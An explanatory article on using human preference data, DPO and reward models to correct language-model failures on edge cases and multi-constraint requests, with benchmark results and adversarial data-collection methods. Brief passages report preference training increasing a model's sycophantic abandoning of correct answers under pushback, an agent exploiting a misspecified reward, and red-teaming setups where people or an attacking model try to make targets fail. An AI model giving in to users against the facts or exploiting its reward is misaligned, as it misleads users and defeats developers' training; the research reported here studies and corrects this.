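# Collecting human preference data to correct failures on edge cases and multi-constraint tasks

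## What is human preference data, and how does it change a model?

Human preference data is a record of people's judgments about what a language model writes. Usually, a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers use these records in post-training, the stages that turn a model that continues text into an assistant that answers requests. The model first imitates example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then trains on preferences, and in some recent pipelines finishes with a round of reinforcement learning. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes this order for two openly documented models, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. Companies still pay people for such judgments. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 system card* lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its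 crowd workers.

Preference data can make a model's answers generally clearer or more helpful. It can also be used more narrowly to correct failures on requests where a roughly right answer is still wrong. Some of these are edge cases, unusual requests where a habit that works on typical ones gives a wrong answer. Others are multi-constraint tasks, which succeed only if one response meets several requirements (constraints) at once. Whether people's choices can correct such failures depends on how those choices change the model.

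### One comparison, from prompt to update

Suppose a school secretary asks a model for a message telling parents that Thursday's trip is cancelled. The message must stay under 60 words, leave out the reason, and direct replies to the school office rather than the class teacher. The developer samples two responses, which differ because the model chooses each word partly at random. The first is warm and well phrased, gives no reason, and runs to 52 words, but it asks parents to reply to the teacher. The second is stiffer but meets all three requirements. An annotator, the person who judges the responses, picks the second.

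The dataset now gains one preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. A training step adjusts the model's parameters so that the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. The model's behaviour shifts over thousands of these steps, each of which changes almost nothing on its own.

The pair does not include a reason for the choice. Nothing marks the word "teacher" as the fault, and the two texts also differ in warmth, length and phrasing. Some collectors also ask how strong the preference is. *Preference Data*, a chapter by Lambert in a textbook on the method, describes five-point scales, which run from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other, and eight-point scales that rule out ties. But developers have often reduced these ratings to a binary label before training.

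Annotators are often asked to choose between outputs rather than score them because comparisons tend to be more consistent. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's comparisons of short video clips, and found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), on chatbots, offers the likely reason: a rater who scores must apply the same standard to every item, while a rater who compares only has to consider the two items in view. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports that eight participants compared captions faster than they rated them, and agreed with each other more. Eight people judging captions is weak evidence, and captions can be judged largely on overall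 impression. An overall impression is less useful when an annotator has six constraints to check and may overlook one.

### Better, not correct

As Lambert points out, a model can learn from a preference label even when every response on offer is wrong, including the chosen one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) isolated this effect with a trivial feature, the number of bold section headings in a response. The starting model wrote 5.9 headings on average. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. But DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains a model directly on preference pairs, raised the average to 81.1 when the chosen responses had three headings and the rejected ones had two. Reversing the labels lowered it to 1.1, and it barely changed when both responses had three headings.

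So the training pushes the model along the difference between the two responses, and it does not stop at the chosen one. In the same work, training the larger Tülu-3-8B-SFT on responses from a 3-billion-parameter model, paired with worse ones from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, raised its average score over eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which drew on far stronger models, gave 63.0. Geng and colleagues labelled the weak pairs without human judges, always counting the 3-billion-parameter model's response as chosen. This rule agreed with GPT-4o, a much stronger model, on 80.5% of pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses the same principle in its preference stage.

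Preference training can teach a model any difference between the preferred and rejected responses, including unintended ones. Blank and colleagues measured how often the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 gave up a correct answer when a user pushed back. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference training, although the data contained no overt examples of this behavior. About half the pairs compared a large model's response with a small model's, and the large model gives in far more often. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected labels on those pairs, the trained model's rate dropped to 0.6%.

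*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how accurately a single feature of style predicts the chosen response when the chosen and rejected responses come from two different models. If the feature appears in a share p of one model's responses and a share q of the other's, the accuracy is ½ + ½|p − q|. For example, if the preferred model uses bullet points 80% of the time and the other 30%, bullet points alone identify the chosen response in 75% of pairs. Adding more pairs from the same two models does not lower that accuracy. On a small Olmo 2 model, data from many generators raised the average of four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while data from a single pair of models lowered it by 0.1. This seems at odds with the gains of Geng and colleagues, though the two teams used different prompts and mostly different models,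 which may partly explain the difference. If both responses come from one model, there is no built-in difference in style between the two sides, but an annotator's preference for, say, longer answers can still introduce one.

### From choices to scores

Training needs a link between a choice and a number. The standard link is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B is

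P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

where exp is the exponential function and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.731, and a lead of 4 gives 0.982. Chess ratings rest on the same idea, as Christiano and colleagues note: the difference in points predicts who wins.

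The model simplifies human judgment by not allowing ties and by reducing all the qualities of a response to one number. A polite message with the wrong reply address and a curt one with the right address are therefore scored on the same scale. The model also implies that people almost never err when the gap between two scores is wide. Christiano and colleagues thought this was unrealistic, so they added a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random.

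A reward model estimates the hidden score. Developers usually take a language model, add a final layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole to minimise this loss, averaged over the dataset:

Reward-model loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here y⁺ is the chosen response, y⁻ is the rejected one, r now stands for the reward model's estimate, and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is small when the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one and grows when it scores lower. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) lists a loss of 0.31 when the chosen response scores higher by 1, 1.31 when it scores lower by 1, and 3.05 when it scores lower by 3.

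Reinforcement learning then uses such a score to train the model. The model writes responses, each response receives a number (the reward), and the update makes high-scoring responses more probable. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because a reward model is accurate only on text like the text it has seen. The reward can come from a reward model, from a program that checks a mathematical answer or counts words, or from a grader applying written criteria (a rubric), as in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026). Whatever the source, training favors high-scoring responses even when the scores are wrong, so a reward model that does well on a test will not necessarily produce a good model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for this kind of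 training, and advises developers to rebuild a good reward model's recipe within their own setup instead of using the finished model.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The penalised objective has an exact best solution, in which each response's probability equals its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled so that everything sums to one. Solving that equation for r expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two responses to one prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

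DPO loss = −log σ(s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻)), with s(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

The symbol π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y after prompt x. π₀(y | x) is the same probability for the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. The constant β sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to that copy. The implicit reward s is positive when a response has become more probable than it was before preference training. Apart from using s as the reward, the formula is the same as the reward-model loss.

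### Why the choice of pairs matters

The gradient of a loss gives the direction and size of a training step. For both losses, each pair's contribution to the gradient is weighted by σ(score of rejected − score of chosen), which is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong ranking.

| Lead of the chosen response | Loss | Weight in the update |
|---|---|---|
| +4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| +1 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
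| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| −1 | 1.313 | 0.731 |

A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a margin of 4 gets a weight of 0.018. A pair that it ranks wrongly by a margin of 1 gets 0.731, about forty times as much. Paying to label pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore changes it very little.

Ordinary sampling produces mostly that kind of pair. If 1% of 10,000 pairs from everyday requests involve an edge case, there are 100 edge-case pairs and 9,900 ordinary ones. Even if every ordinary pair is at +4 and every edge-case pair is at −1, the ordinary pairs still carry about 71% of the total weight because there are so many more of them. If the model also gets the edge case wrong four times in five, only about 32 of the 100 edge-case pairs will contrast a right answer with a wrong one, because two independent responses will usually both be wrong.

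Real datasets can be sparser than this. Blank and colleagues searched the roughly 260,000 pairs in Olmo 3's preference data for conversations in which the user corrects a fact, and found 11 (0.004%).

DPO measures its implicit reward against the reference model. At the first step, the model being trained is identical to the reference model, so every s is zero and every pair gets a weight of 0.5, including pairs on which the model already behaves well. The 100 edge cases then make up 1% of the total weight, and their share grows only as the model learns the common pairs.

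The other qualification concerns responses that are almost right. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed in *When Distance Distracts* that a reward model's update depends both on the weight above and on how far apart the two responses lie in the model's internal representation. Two texts that differ in one decisive detail lie close together, so their gradients nearly cancel and the update is weak even when the model ranks the pair wrongly. Among pairs with nearly the same ranking error, updates grew steadily with distance. Reasoning problems, where a single slip can ruin an otherwise good solution, got the weakest updates of the four categories examined. To correct for this, the researchers scaled each pair's loss inversely with distance, which improved accuracy on the reasoning category by more than 5% in some settings. If the secretary's two messages differed only in the reply address, they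 would produce a weaker update than the weight of 0.731 suggests.

### Whose responses to compare

The two responses could come from any model or from a person, but the usual advice is to sample them from the model being trained or a recent saved version of it. Data collected this way is called "on-policy", since "policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model that produces the outputs. The simplest reason to use it is that making an error less likely does little good if the model never commits that error.

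*P²-DPO* (2026) gives a mathematical reason as well. If the reference model assigns a response almost no probability, a tiny absolute increase makes the ratio π/π₀ very large. The implicit reward then rises sharply, and the weight on the pair falls towards zero while the model is still very unlikely to write the response. The paper calls such responses impossible to learn, but this is strictly true only if the probability is exactly zero, which language models do not ordinarily assign.

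A model's writing also changes as it trains, so old samples stop resembling what it produces. Christiano and colleagues saw an early version of this problem when they gathered comparisons only at the start of training, using a program with access to the true score instead of a human judge. On the game Pong, the resulting player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

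Results with language models mostly favour training on responses newly sampled from the model itself. *CroCo* (2026) reports that a 9-billion-parameter model gained at most 1.7 points, and often nothing, from pairs written by another model, but improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained on its own responses. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found an exception in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*. They scored models by how often a judge preferred their answers to reference answers, corrected for length. One round of training on its own responses raised Llama-3's score from 24.6% to 34.0%, compared with 27.7% for a fixed dataset. Zephyr, a weaker starting model, scored 20.8% with the fixed dataset but only 13.7% with its own responses. After that first round, however, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own responses and only 3.0 from more fixed data. One plausible explanation is that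 a model must be able to produce some good responses before it can benefit from comparisons of its own output. A preference model supplied the labels in this study, and the test measured general quality, so the result applies to edge cases only by analogy.

Using fully fresh data also requires a way to score responses during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an automated method called online DPO. At every step, the current model generates several responses, a reward model scores them, and the DPO loss updates the model using the best and worst as a pair. Human annotators cannot work that fast. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise in which developers sample a batch from the latest version of the model before training starts or resumes, and may mix it with older data. Commercially collected human labels also arrive in batches. Lambert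 describes a smaller contract, at about $500,000, with weekly batches for six weeks. The early batches go largely to calibration, and the team hopes to see the model improve by week four or five.

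## Why do capable models fail on edge cases and on requests with many constraints?

Capable models still make mistakes on multi-constraint tasks and on edge cases, for different reasons. When a request has many constraints, a model can often meet each one alone, but it occasionally misses one, and more constraints make at least one miss more likely. On an edge case, the model follows a habit that does not fit the request. A second attempt often fixes a missed constraint but is much less likely to fix an error that comes from habit.

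### How small misses multiply

Suppose a request has 20 constraints, and a model meets each of them 95% of the time. Suppose also that the misses are independent, so that breaking one constraint makes breaking another neither more nor less likely. The chance of meeting all 20 is then 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, which is 36%. In general:

task pass rate = qᵏ

Here q is the constraint pass rate (the share of single constraints the model meets), k is the number of constraints per task, and the task pass rate is the share of tasks on which the model meets every constraint. With k = 20, raising q from 95% to 99% lifts the task pass rate to 82%. A 90% task pass rate requires a q of about 99.5%, which means missing about one constraint in 190 instead of one in 20.

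If a model has a 95% chance of meeting each of 20 independent constraints, 38% of its responses break exactly one constraint and 36% break none. So most failures are coherent responses that break only one constraint.

### How often models meet every constraint

*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen et al., 2026) tested 14 models on conversations in which a user states constraints along the way. The benchmark scores only the last response, which must meet every constraint stated so far. One part has 1,245 tasks with one to three constraints on form that a program can check, such as using a keyword a set number of times. The other has 1,471 tasks with rubrics of one to 20 yes-or-no items, such as keeping up a persona. Programs check some items, and LLM judges (language models that decide whether a response meets a criterion) check the rest. Xu and colleagues kept a task only if a strong model, GPT-5.4 or Claude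 Opus 4.6, met every constraint in at least one of up to eight attempts, so a low score can't simply mean that the tasks are impossible.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of the program-checked tasks, and the average was 25.1%. These constraints are hard even one at a time, since the models met only 37.5% of them. One requires a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order, and 12 of the 14 models failed it in all 369 attempts. The rubric part is closer to the worked example, because the models met 90.6% of the items but passed only 53.0% to 76.5% of the tasks.

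Some failures are very small. In one conversation, the user wanted a poem in which the last word of each sentence becomes the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 ended a sentence with "sea" and opened the next with "Sea-light". The poem failed, even though the other two links were right and it also kept a separate rule from the first turn.

Forgetting seems to explain little of these failures. The constraint pass rate showed no trend between four and ten user turns, and models met constraints from the opening turn about as often as recent ones. Forgetting may matter more in much longer conversations. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews SEQUOR, a test in which accuracy over 50 turns fell by more than 11% with one constraint and by more than 38% with several.

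Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, helped more than model size did. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5 27B passed 37.6% of the program-checked tasks, up from 22.3%, but produced about eight times as much output. Going from the 4-billion-parameter version to the 27-billion one added only about 7 points. The main comparison ran nearly all the open-weight models (which anyone can download) without reasoning and the proprietary ones with it, so it exaggerates the gap between them. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5 27B would have ranked second, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, although that run also used different sampling settings.

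Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model plan around the constraints and check them before answering. Checking may help more than planning. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) told three models to plan before writing and found no consistent gain over a control matched for length. Having the models check and revise their own responses in a second pass added 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 3.7 for GPT-5.5 and nothing for Claude 4.7 Opus.

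Vasileva also tested newer models, with one to 12 program-checked constraints per task. GPT-5.5 did best, meeting every constraint on 64.2% of the tasks, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.2. Its task pass rate first dropped below half at seven constraints. Claude 4.7 Opus reached that point at six, and 12 of the 15 models reached it at three or fewer. Neither test covers the strongest models of late 2026, and scores are rising so fast that the absolute figures will become outdated, but the way misses compound will probably hold for longer.

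### Do constraints fail independently?

If they did, a model's pass rate on tasks with one constraint would predict its pass rate on tasks with two or three. The table compares that prediction with the results on Xu and colleagues' program-checked tasks.

| Model | One constraint | Two, predicted | Two, observed | Three, predicted | Three, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3% | 35.2% | 42.5% | 20.9% | 31.6% |
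| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 16.6% | 27.6% | 6.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.4% | 2.7% | 9.8% | 0.4% | 4.2% |

Every model does worse with each added constraint, but success rates fall more slowly than they would if meeting one constraint were independent of meeting the others. With three constraints, most models succeed about a third as often as they do with one, and the two Gemini models succeed about half as often. If the constraints were independent, Claude Opus 4.6 would have succeeded only a sixth as often.

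Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to some tasks in which every constraint is hard, so missed constraints are concentrated in those tasks. Of the 1,168 tasks in this analysis, 36% were failed by all 14 models and 4% by none.

Bunching of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose every task has three constraints, and the model meets each one 70% of the time on the easy half of tasks and 10% of the time on the hard half. The average is 40%, close to the figure for Claude Opus 4.6. If the constraints were independent across all tasks, the model would pass 6% of them. Instead, it passes 34% of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones, which makes 17% overall. The whole excess comes from mixing easy and hard tasks, because within each group, meeting one constraint doesn't make the model more likely to meet the next.

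The rule of keeping only solvable tasks probably contributes as well. A task survived only if the strong model could meet all its constraints in a single response, so the rule removed more of the hard constraints and awkward combinations from tasks with more constraints. The constraints left in those tasks should therefore be easier on average, which is consistent with models meeting 33.4% of the constraints that stood alone and 40.1% of those that came in pairs. For Claude Opus 4.6, using the rate from pairs raises the two-constraint prediction from 17% to 22%, about halfway to the observed 28%. At three constraints, the same correction raises the prediction only from 6.7% to 7.6%, compared with an observed 15.3%, so most of the excess there needs another explanation, such as shared difficulty.

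Xu and colleagues report that, averaged over all the models, the rate of passing every constraint is higher than it would be if the constraints were independent, by 3.0 percentage points at two constraints and 6.0 at three. These figures fit the higher rates from multi-constraint tasks better than the single-constraint rates in the table. With constraint pass rates near 40%, an excess of 3 points corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.12 between two constraints, where 0 means independence and 1 means they always pass or fail together.

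Vasileva measured that correlation directly for 601 pairs of constraints and found an average of 0.067. The highest correlations, around 0.5, were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For instance, if a response has the wrong number of sentences, every constraint that relies on the sentence count fails. The two studies roughly agree that misses are only weakly correlated, but over several constraints even a weak correlation can double the task pass rate.

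Correlation between rubric items matters even more for long rubrics. On the 24 tasks with 15 to 20 rubric items, models met 84% of the items on average. If they met each item independently, they would pass fewer than 10% of these tasks, but they passed 28.3% on average. The sample is small, and some of the excess may come from the grading. Each LLM judge graded all of a task's items in one call, so a generous reading of a response could have made many verdicts more lenient at once.

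The simple formula therefore underestimates how many tasks a model will pass, but a model with a high constraint pass rate can still have a low task pass rate.

### When one constraint makes another harder

The formula also assumes that q stays the same however many constraints a request has. Xu and colleagues found it roughly flat from one to three constraints. Vasileva tested up to 12 and found that each extra constraint cut the average rate to about 92% of its previous level, from 72% with one constraint to 41% with eight. Part of the disagreement may come from the solvability rule, which would hide a decline by leaving easier constraints in the larger tasks.

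Compliance drops most for requirements that a model must track throughout a response. It fell about twice as fast for limits on sentence or paragraph counts as for rules about particular words. In many of these failures, the model came close to complying. For example, a 48-word response to a request for exactly 50 words scored 0.96 on a scale of partial compliance but still failed.

Constraints can also interfere with each other. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), a study of older models, tested a rule on the number of characters per line of code. Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the rule 99% of the time when it was the only one, and Claude 3.5 did so 97% of the time. With five other style rules added, the rates fell to 20% and 2%. The other rules may have made the lines longer. Multiplying the success rates for each rule on its own would not have predicted this drop.

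Xue, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CCR-Bench*, argue that adding up separate constraints misrepresents real complexity. They wrote 174 tasks, including workflows with nested steps and cases from medical records. In 64 of the tasks, the demands on content and format are entangled. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest rate of meeting every constraint on those 64 tasks, at 16.6%, although it met 75.5% of the constraints when they were counted individually.

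Each of those tasks has between two and six constraints. If the model had a 75.5% chance of meeting each constraint independently, it would pass 57% of tasks with two constraints and 19% of tasks with six. Its actual pass rate is lower than independence would predict even if every task had six constraints, so the failures seem to be spread across many tasks instead of concentrated in a few. In an extreme case, a model that always broke exactly one of four constraints would meet 75% of the constraints but pass none of the tasks.

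Format is the likely cause. Models met 57% to 67% of the constraints on formatting and structure, and mostly between 75% and 99% of those on content and context. Xue and colleagues attribute the gap to entanglement between constraints. A word limit, for example, restricts how a model can satisfy the other constraints. A format rule that models break in most tasks would produce many responses with a single fault. The exact figures are less reliable than the pattern because the sample is small, the models date from 2025, and a language model did part of the grading.

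The number of constraints is therefore a crude measure of difficulty. Kutomanov tried to isolate its effect by giving GPT-4o mini lists of rules that each replace one word with another in a meaningless text. The model made 95% of the replacements correctly with about 37 rules, or with about 18 when every word needed replacing. The experiment shows that adding rules lowers accuracy even when none of them conflict, although the model is old and small and real requests rarely consist of equal, unrelated rules. According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), several teams have now replicated the finding that accuracy declines as the number of instructions grows.

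Extra attempts help less than they would if every failure were due to chance. Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each task and counted a success if any attempt met every constraint. This added at most 22 to 24 points at any number of constraints, whereas independent attempts would have added 51 to 54. The models were evidently failing the same tasks repeatedly, either because the tasks were too hard for them or because they kept making the same mistake.

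### What counts as an edge case

An edge case here is any unusual request on which a model's habits fail, even if the request is simple. In *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), a small Llama model avoided commas in 99.2% of responses when instructed to, but avoided colons in only 65.8%. The failures came largely from headings such as "Step 1:", which the model had learned to write as part of its usual layout. A Qwen model of similar size avoided colons in 96.7% of responses. An instruction that is trivial for one model can therefore be an edge case for another with different habits.

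Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, use the term differently. For them, a request is at the edge if it has at least one of these features:

- objectives that normally fit together conflict;
- people with a legitimate stake disagree about what a good response would be;
- information is missing, so that the model cannot responsibly answer in one go.

One example is a form that asks for a film's "Initial Exhibition Date" without defining the term. The film had a festival premiere, a run in cinemas, a virtual cinema event and a streaming release. Gemini 2.5 Flash entered the date of the virtual event, but it should have asked what the term meant or flagged the ambiguity.

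Bao and colleagues wrote 91 such prompts with help from language models and collected 364 responses from four models. Only 13.7% of the responses recognised the difficulty and handled it properly, or 27.2% counting partial successes.

These figures do not show how common such failures are in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the prompts to look routine while hiding a difficulty and tested no ordinary prompts for comparison. The four models, among them Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were already dated. An LLM judge scored each response only once. On a sample of 50 responses, the judge agreed with the majority of three human researchers 84% of the time, but only 71% of the time on the 14 responses to prompts with missing information. It too often accepted responses that expressed uncertainty but then gave a definite answer anyway. If that pattern holds across the full set,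 the models did even worse on prompts with missing information than their scores suggest.

The two definitions overlap. The film form fits both, since the date is missing and filling in a plausible one is a habit that usually works. The ban on colons fits only the plain sense, because it involves no conflict, disagreement or missing information. Other prompts in the pilot have no agreed answer. In one, 85% of residents want an amphitheatre in place of a quiet park, and elderly and disabled residents would lose out. A preference label on that prompt partly reflects which side the annotator took. The plain sense is more useful for correcting a model's mistakes, because the label can be right or wrong. Cases of missing information belong under it too, though the right response may be to ask a question.

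Models can also consistently favor one kind of instruction over another when the two conflict. Vasileva included tasks that no response could satisfy, such as avoiding the letter "e" while including the word "telephone". When a required word contained a banned letter, models included the word 73% of the time and never avoided the letter. All 15 models showed this preference. A user who cared more about the ban would get the wrong result nearly every time, even after trying again.

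### Answering by resemblance

Failures like these suggest approximate reasoning, in which a model answers based on similar cases it has seen instead of working through the one it was given. Wrong answers alone are weak evidence of this, since a model may also fail because the problem is hard or the wording is unclear. A better test is to change a detail that shouldn't matter and see whether the answer changes.

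Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios. In one, soup is on the stove and Ali turns the stove on. People and models correctly answered that the soup gets warmer. When the soup is on the table instead, it should get colder, but both groups still tended to choose "warmer". The specific food also mattered, as 79% of people answered correctly when coffee was on the table, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew.

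One objection is that people may read more into the scenario than it contains. They may assume that a stove matters because the story mentions it, and stew is usually in a pot on a stove. People often repeated their errors when they saw the same question again, which rules out inattention but not a consistent misreading. Even so, the coffee and stew versions have the same structure, so the difference between them must come from resemblance, through what people associate with each food, whichever answer one considers correct.

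Studdiford and Lupyan then examined the models' attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text. They measured whether each head's effect on the answer depended more on incidental content (a painting or a mountain) or on the relation that decides the answer (north or south), and found heads of both kinds. Switching off the heads most sensitive to content quickly made a model's pattern of answers less like people's, while switching off those most sensitive to the relation had less effect than switching off heads at random.

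This supports the view that resemblance drives the human-like answers in these models. It does not show that models lack abstract reasoning, as Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge. The strongest models in the study also made fewer of the errors. GPT-5.2 answered 87% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek-R1 90%, compared with 71% for people. The researchers suspect that these models have learned to adapt better to the task without reasoning more abstractly, but they could not inspect the strongest models' internals to confirm this.

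Answering a request as if it were a similar, earlier one is often sensible, because most requests do resemble earlier ones. It becomes a problem when one unusual detail determines the correct answer and the rest of the request suggests a different one. Preference data can correct the resulting mistake only if the annotator notices the detail, and people miss many of the same details as models. An annotator who misses it will choose the response with the mistake, and training on that label will reinforce it.

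## How do data collectors find the requests on which a model fails?

Ordinary requests rarely expose the failures that developers most want to correct, so collectors have to search for them. They can ask people to write prompts on which a model fails, look for complaints in real conversations, use reward models to pick out doubtful response pairs, or sort test results by skill. Each method finds some kinds of failure more easily than others.

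### Writing prompts to defeat a live model

In adversarial collection, people try to write prompts that make a live model fail. They see each response immediately and can adapt the next prompt. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) used this method on models that answered questions by copying a phrase from a passage. An annotator read the passage, wrote a question and highlighted the right answer. The model answered the same question, and a program compared the two answers word by word. If the answers overlapped enough, the model's answer counted as correct and the annotator tried again. The dataset included only questions that the model got wrong.

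Annotators earned $2 for each set of up to five winning questions, which took them nine to twelve minutes on average. The project's 36,000 questions cost about $27,000, or 75 cents each. A request with many constraints would cost more, because someone has to check the response against each constraint.

Annotators wrote questions intended to make three successively stronger models, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, fail. They succeeded 59% of the time against BiDAF and 44% against RoBERTa. The stronger the model, the less the questions resembled ordinary ones. RoBERTa scored 82.8 out of 100 on an ordinary test after training on ordinary questions, 80.0 after training on questions that BiDAF had failed, and 72.1 after training on questions that RoBERTa itself had failed. Adding the questions that models had failed to a large set of ordinary ones avoided this loss.

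Some of the failures were also specific to one trained copy of a model. The researchers retrained BERT on the same data with a different random seed, and the new copy correctly answered 19.7% of the questions that had been selected because the original got them wrong. A question that the model could have answered either correctly or incorrectly enters the dataset only if the model happens to get it wrong, so the dataset makes the model look worse than it is. *Beat the AI* suggests using several models as opponents to reduce the dependence on one copy.

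Chance also plays a role because current chat models pick their words partly at random. If a model fails a prompt one time in ten, an annotator who tries many such prompts will still catch many failures. Running each prompt several times separates these occasional failures from consistent ones. Both kinds matter, but training on a preference pair that corrects an occasional failure may improve the model little if it already gets the request right nine times in ten.

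Collectors often pay writers a bonus for each failure. This gives writers a reason to submit questions with no clear answer, so someone else should confirm each failure. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) asked three other workers to check each question and paid the bonus only for confirmed failures. The table shows how often the model failed on valid questions and how long annotators took to produce one confirmed failure.

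| How annotators wrote questions | Model's error rate | Median time per confirmed failure |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt to defeat the model | 0.6% | 3.2 hours |
| Bonus for defeating it | 1.9% | 81 minutes |
| Bonus, with suggested questions and answers | 9.5% | 11 minutes |

The suggestions in the last row came from a generative assistant, a second model that proposes questions for the annotator to accept, edit or reject. It was trained on earlier adversarial questions, and it started with the proposed questions that the target model answered worst.

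Having people write adversarial questions with suggestions from a generator was the fastest way to find failures, but it did not produce the best training data overall. A model trained on those questions scored 55.2 on a collection of tests from other sources, compared with 58.8 for adversarial questions written without suggestions and 52.0 for ordinary questions. No assisted setting beat 58.8, although several did better on the hardest adversarial tests. The assisted questions may have scored lower overall because suggestions from a single generator cover a narrower range than questions people invent themselves. Researchers disagree about whether adversarial data helps on ordinary tests at all, and a randomized trial from 2021 gave reasons for doubt.

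Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) described the work from the annotator's side in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*. The three, all with postgraduate training in linguistics or language processing, wrote 100 questions against a strong model. Working alone, they needed about 26 minutes per success. The automatic scoring missed 10 of the model's failures, mainly because it accepted any answer that shared enough words with the right one. For example, it accepted the model's answer that a walkway was open until 3:30 pm, when the passage gave the closing time as 6:00 pm, or 9:00 pm in summer.

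They also noticed that the model tended to give short answers, and they exploited this by asking for things like the "full location" of a story. They thought many of their successful questions were unnatural and probably unhelpful for real use. People who are rewarded for winning tend to repeat a trick that works. Limiting how much each person contributes can help prevent this. *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, accepts at most three prompts per expert. It also keeps only typical, frequent tasks, so someone collecting edge cases would have to drop that rule.

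Another safeguard is to assign each person a specific target. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese et al., 2022) describes how DeepMind did this for Sparrow, a dialogue model. DeepMind split good behaviour into separate rules, showed each participant one rule, and asked them to try to make the model break it and then judge whether it had. Sparrow broke the rules in 8% of these attempts. A collector could do the same with constraints by asking one person to make the model send replies to the wrong address and another to make it exceed a word limit. This spreads the effort across known types of failure but is unlikely to reveal a type that nobody has thought of.

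Language models can now both write the test prompts and judge the responses. In *AdversaBench* (2026), an attacking model rewrites a starting prompt, the target model responds, and three LLM judges vote on whether it failed. Another judge settles disagreements, and the process repeats for up to five rounds. The 45 starting prompts include strict formatting rules and bans on particular letters. Automation removes the human work from each attempt, but the search still starts from prompts that people chose and overlooks any failure that the judges miss.

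### Complaints in real conversations

Users run into failures during ordinary use, and some complain. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) turned such complaints into preference pairs in *WildFeedback*. They started with 148,715 conversations between users and ChatGPT. GPT-4 checked each user message for nine signs of dissatisfaction, such as pointing out a factual error or asking for a revision, and found at least one in about 9% of the conversations.

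When a user objects to a response, the conversation up to that point becomes the prompt, and the response becomes the rejected one. The objection doesn't supply a better response, so GPT-4 summarises what the user seems to want and uses the summary to write the chosen one. In a second version of the dataset, the model being trained writes both responses and sees the summary only when writing the chosen one.

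The user never sees the chosen response, so the label depends on how well GPT-4 interpreted the complaint and acted on it. Shi and colleagues checked 500 pairs by giving a GPT-4 judge the summary of the user's wishes. The judge chose GPT-4's new responses more than 70% of the time, but chose smaller models' new responses only about half the time. The researchers then discarded the smaller models' pairs that failed this check.

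Training on the GPT-4 version raised the small model Phi 3 from 24.3% to 34.9% on a general test of response quality. Training on the same number of prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used general dataset, raised it to 32.5%, so most of the gain did not require user complaints. The test did not measure whether the model stopped making the mistakes that users had complained about.

Complaints are hard to detect reliably. GPT-4's labels for dissatisfaction agreed only moderately with human annotators' labels, with a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators agreed with each other about as well. They were also judging how a message reads, while only the user knows whether the response was satisfactory.

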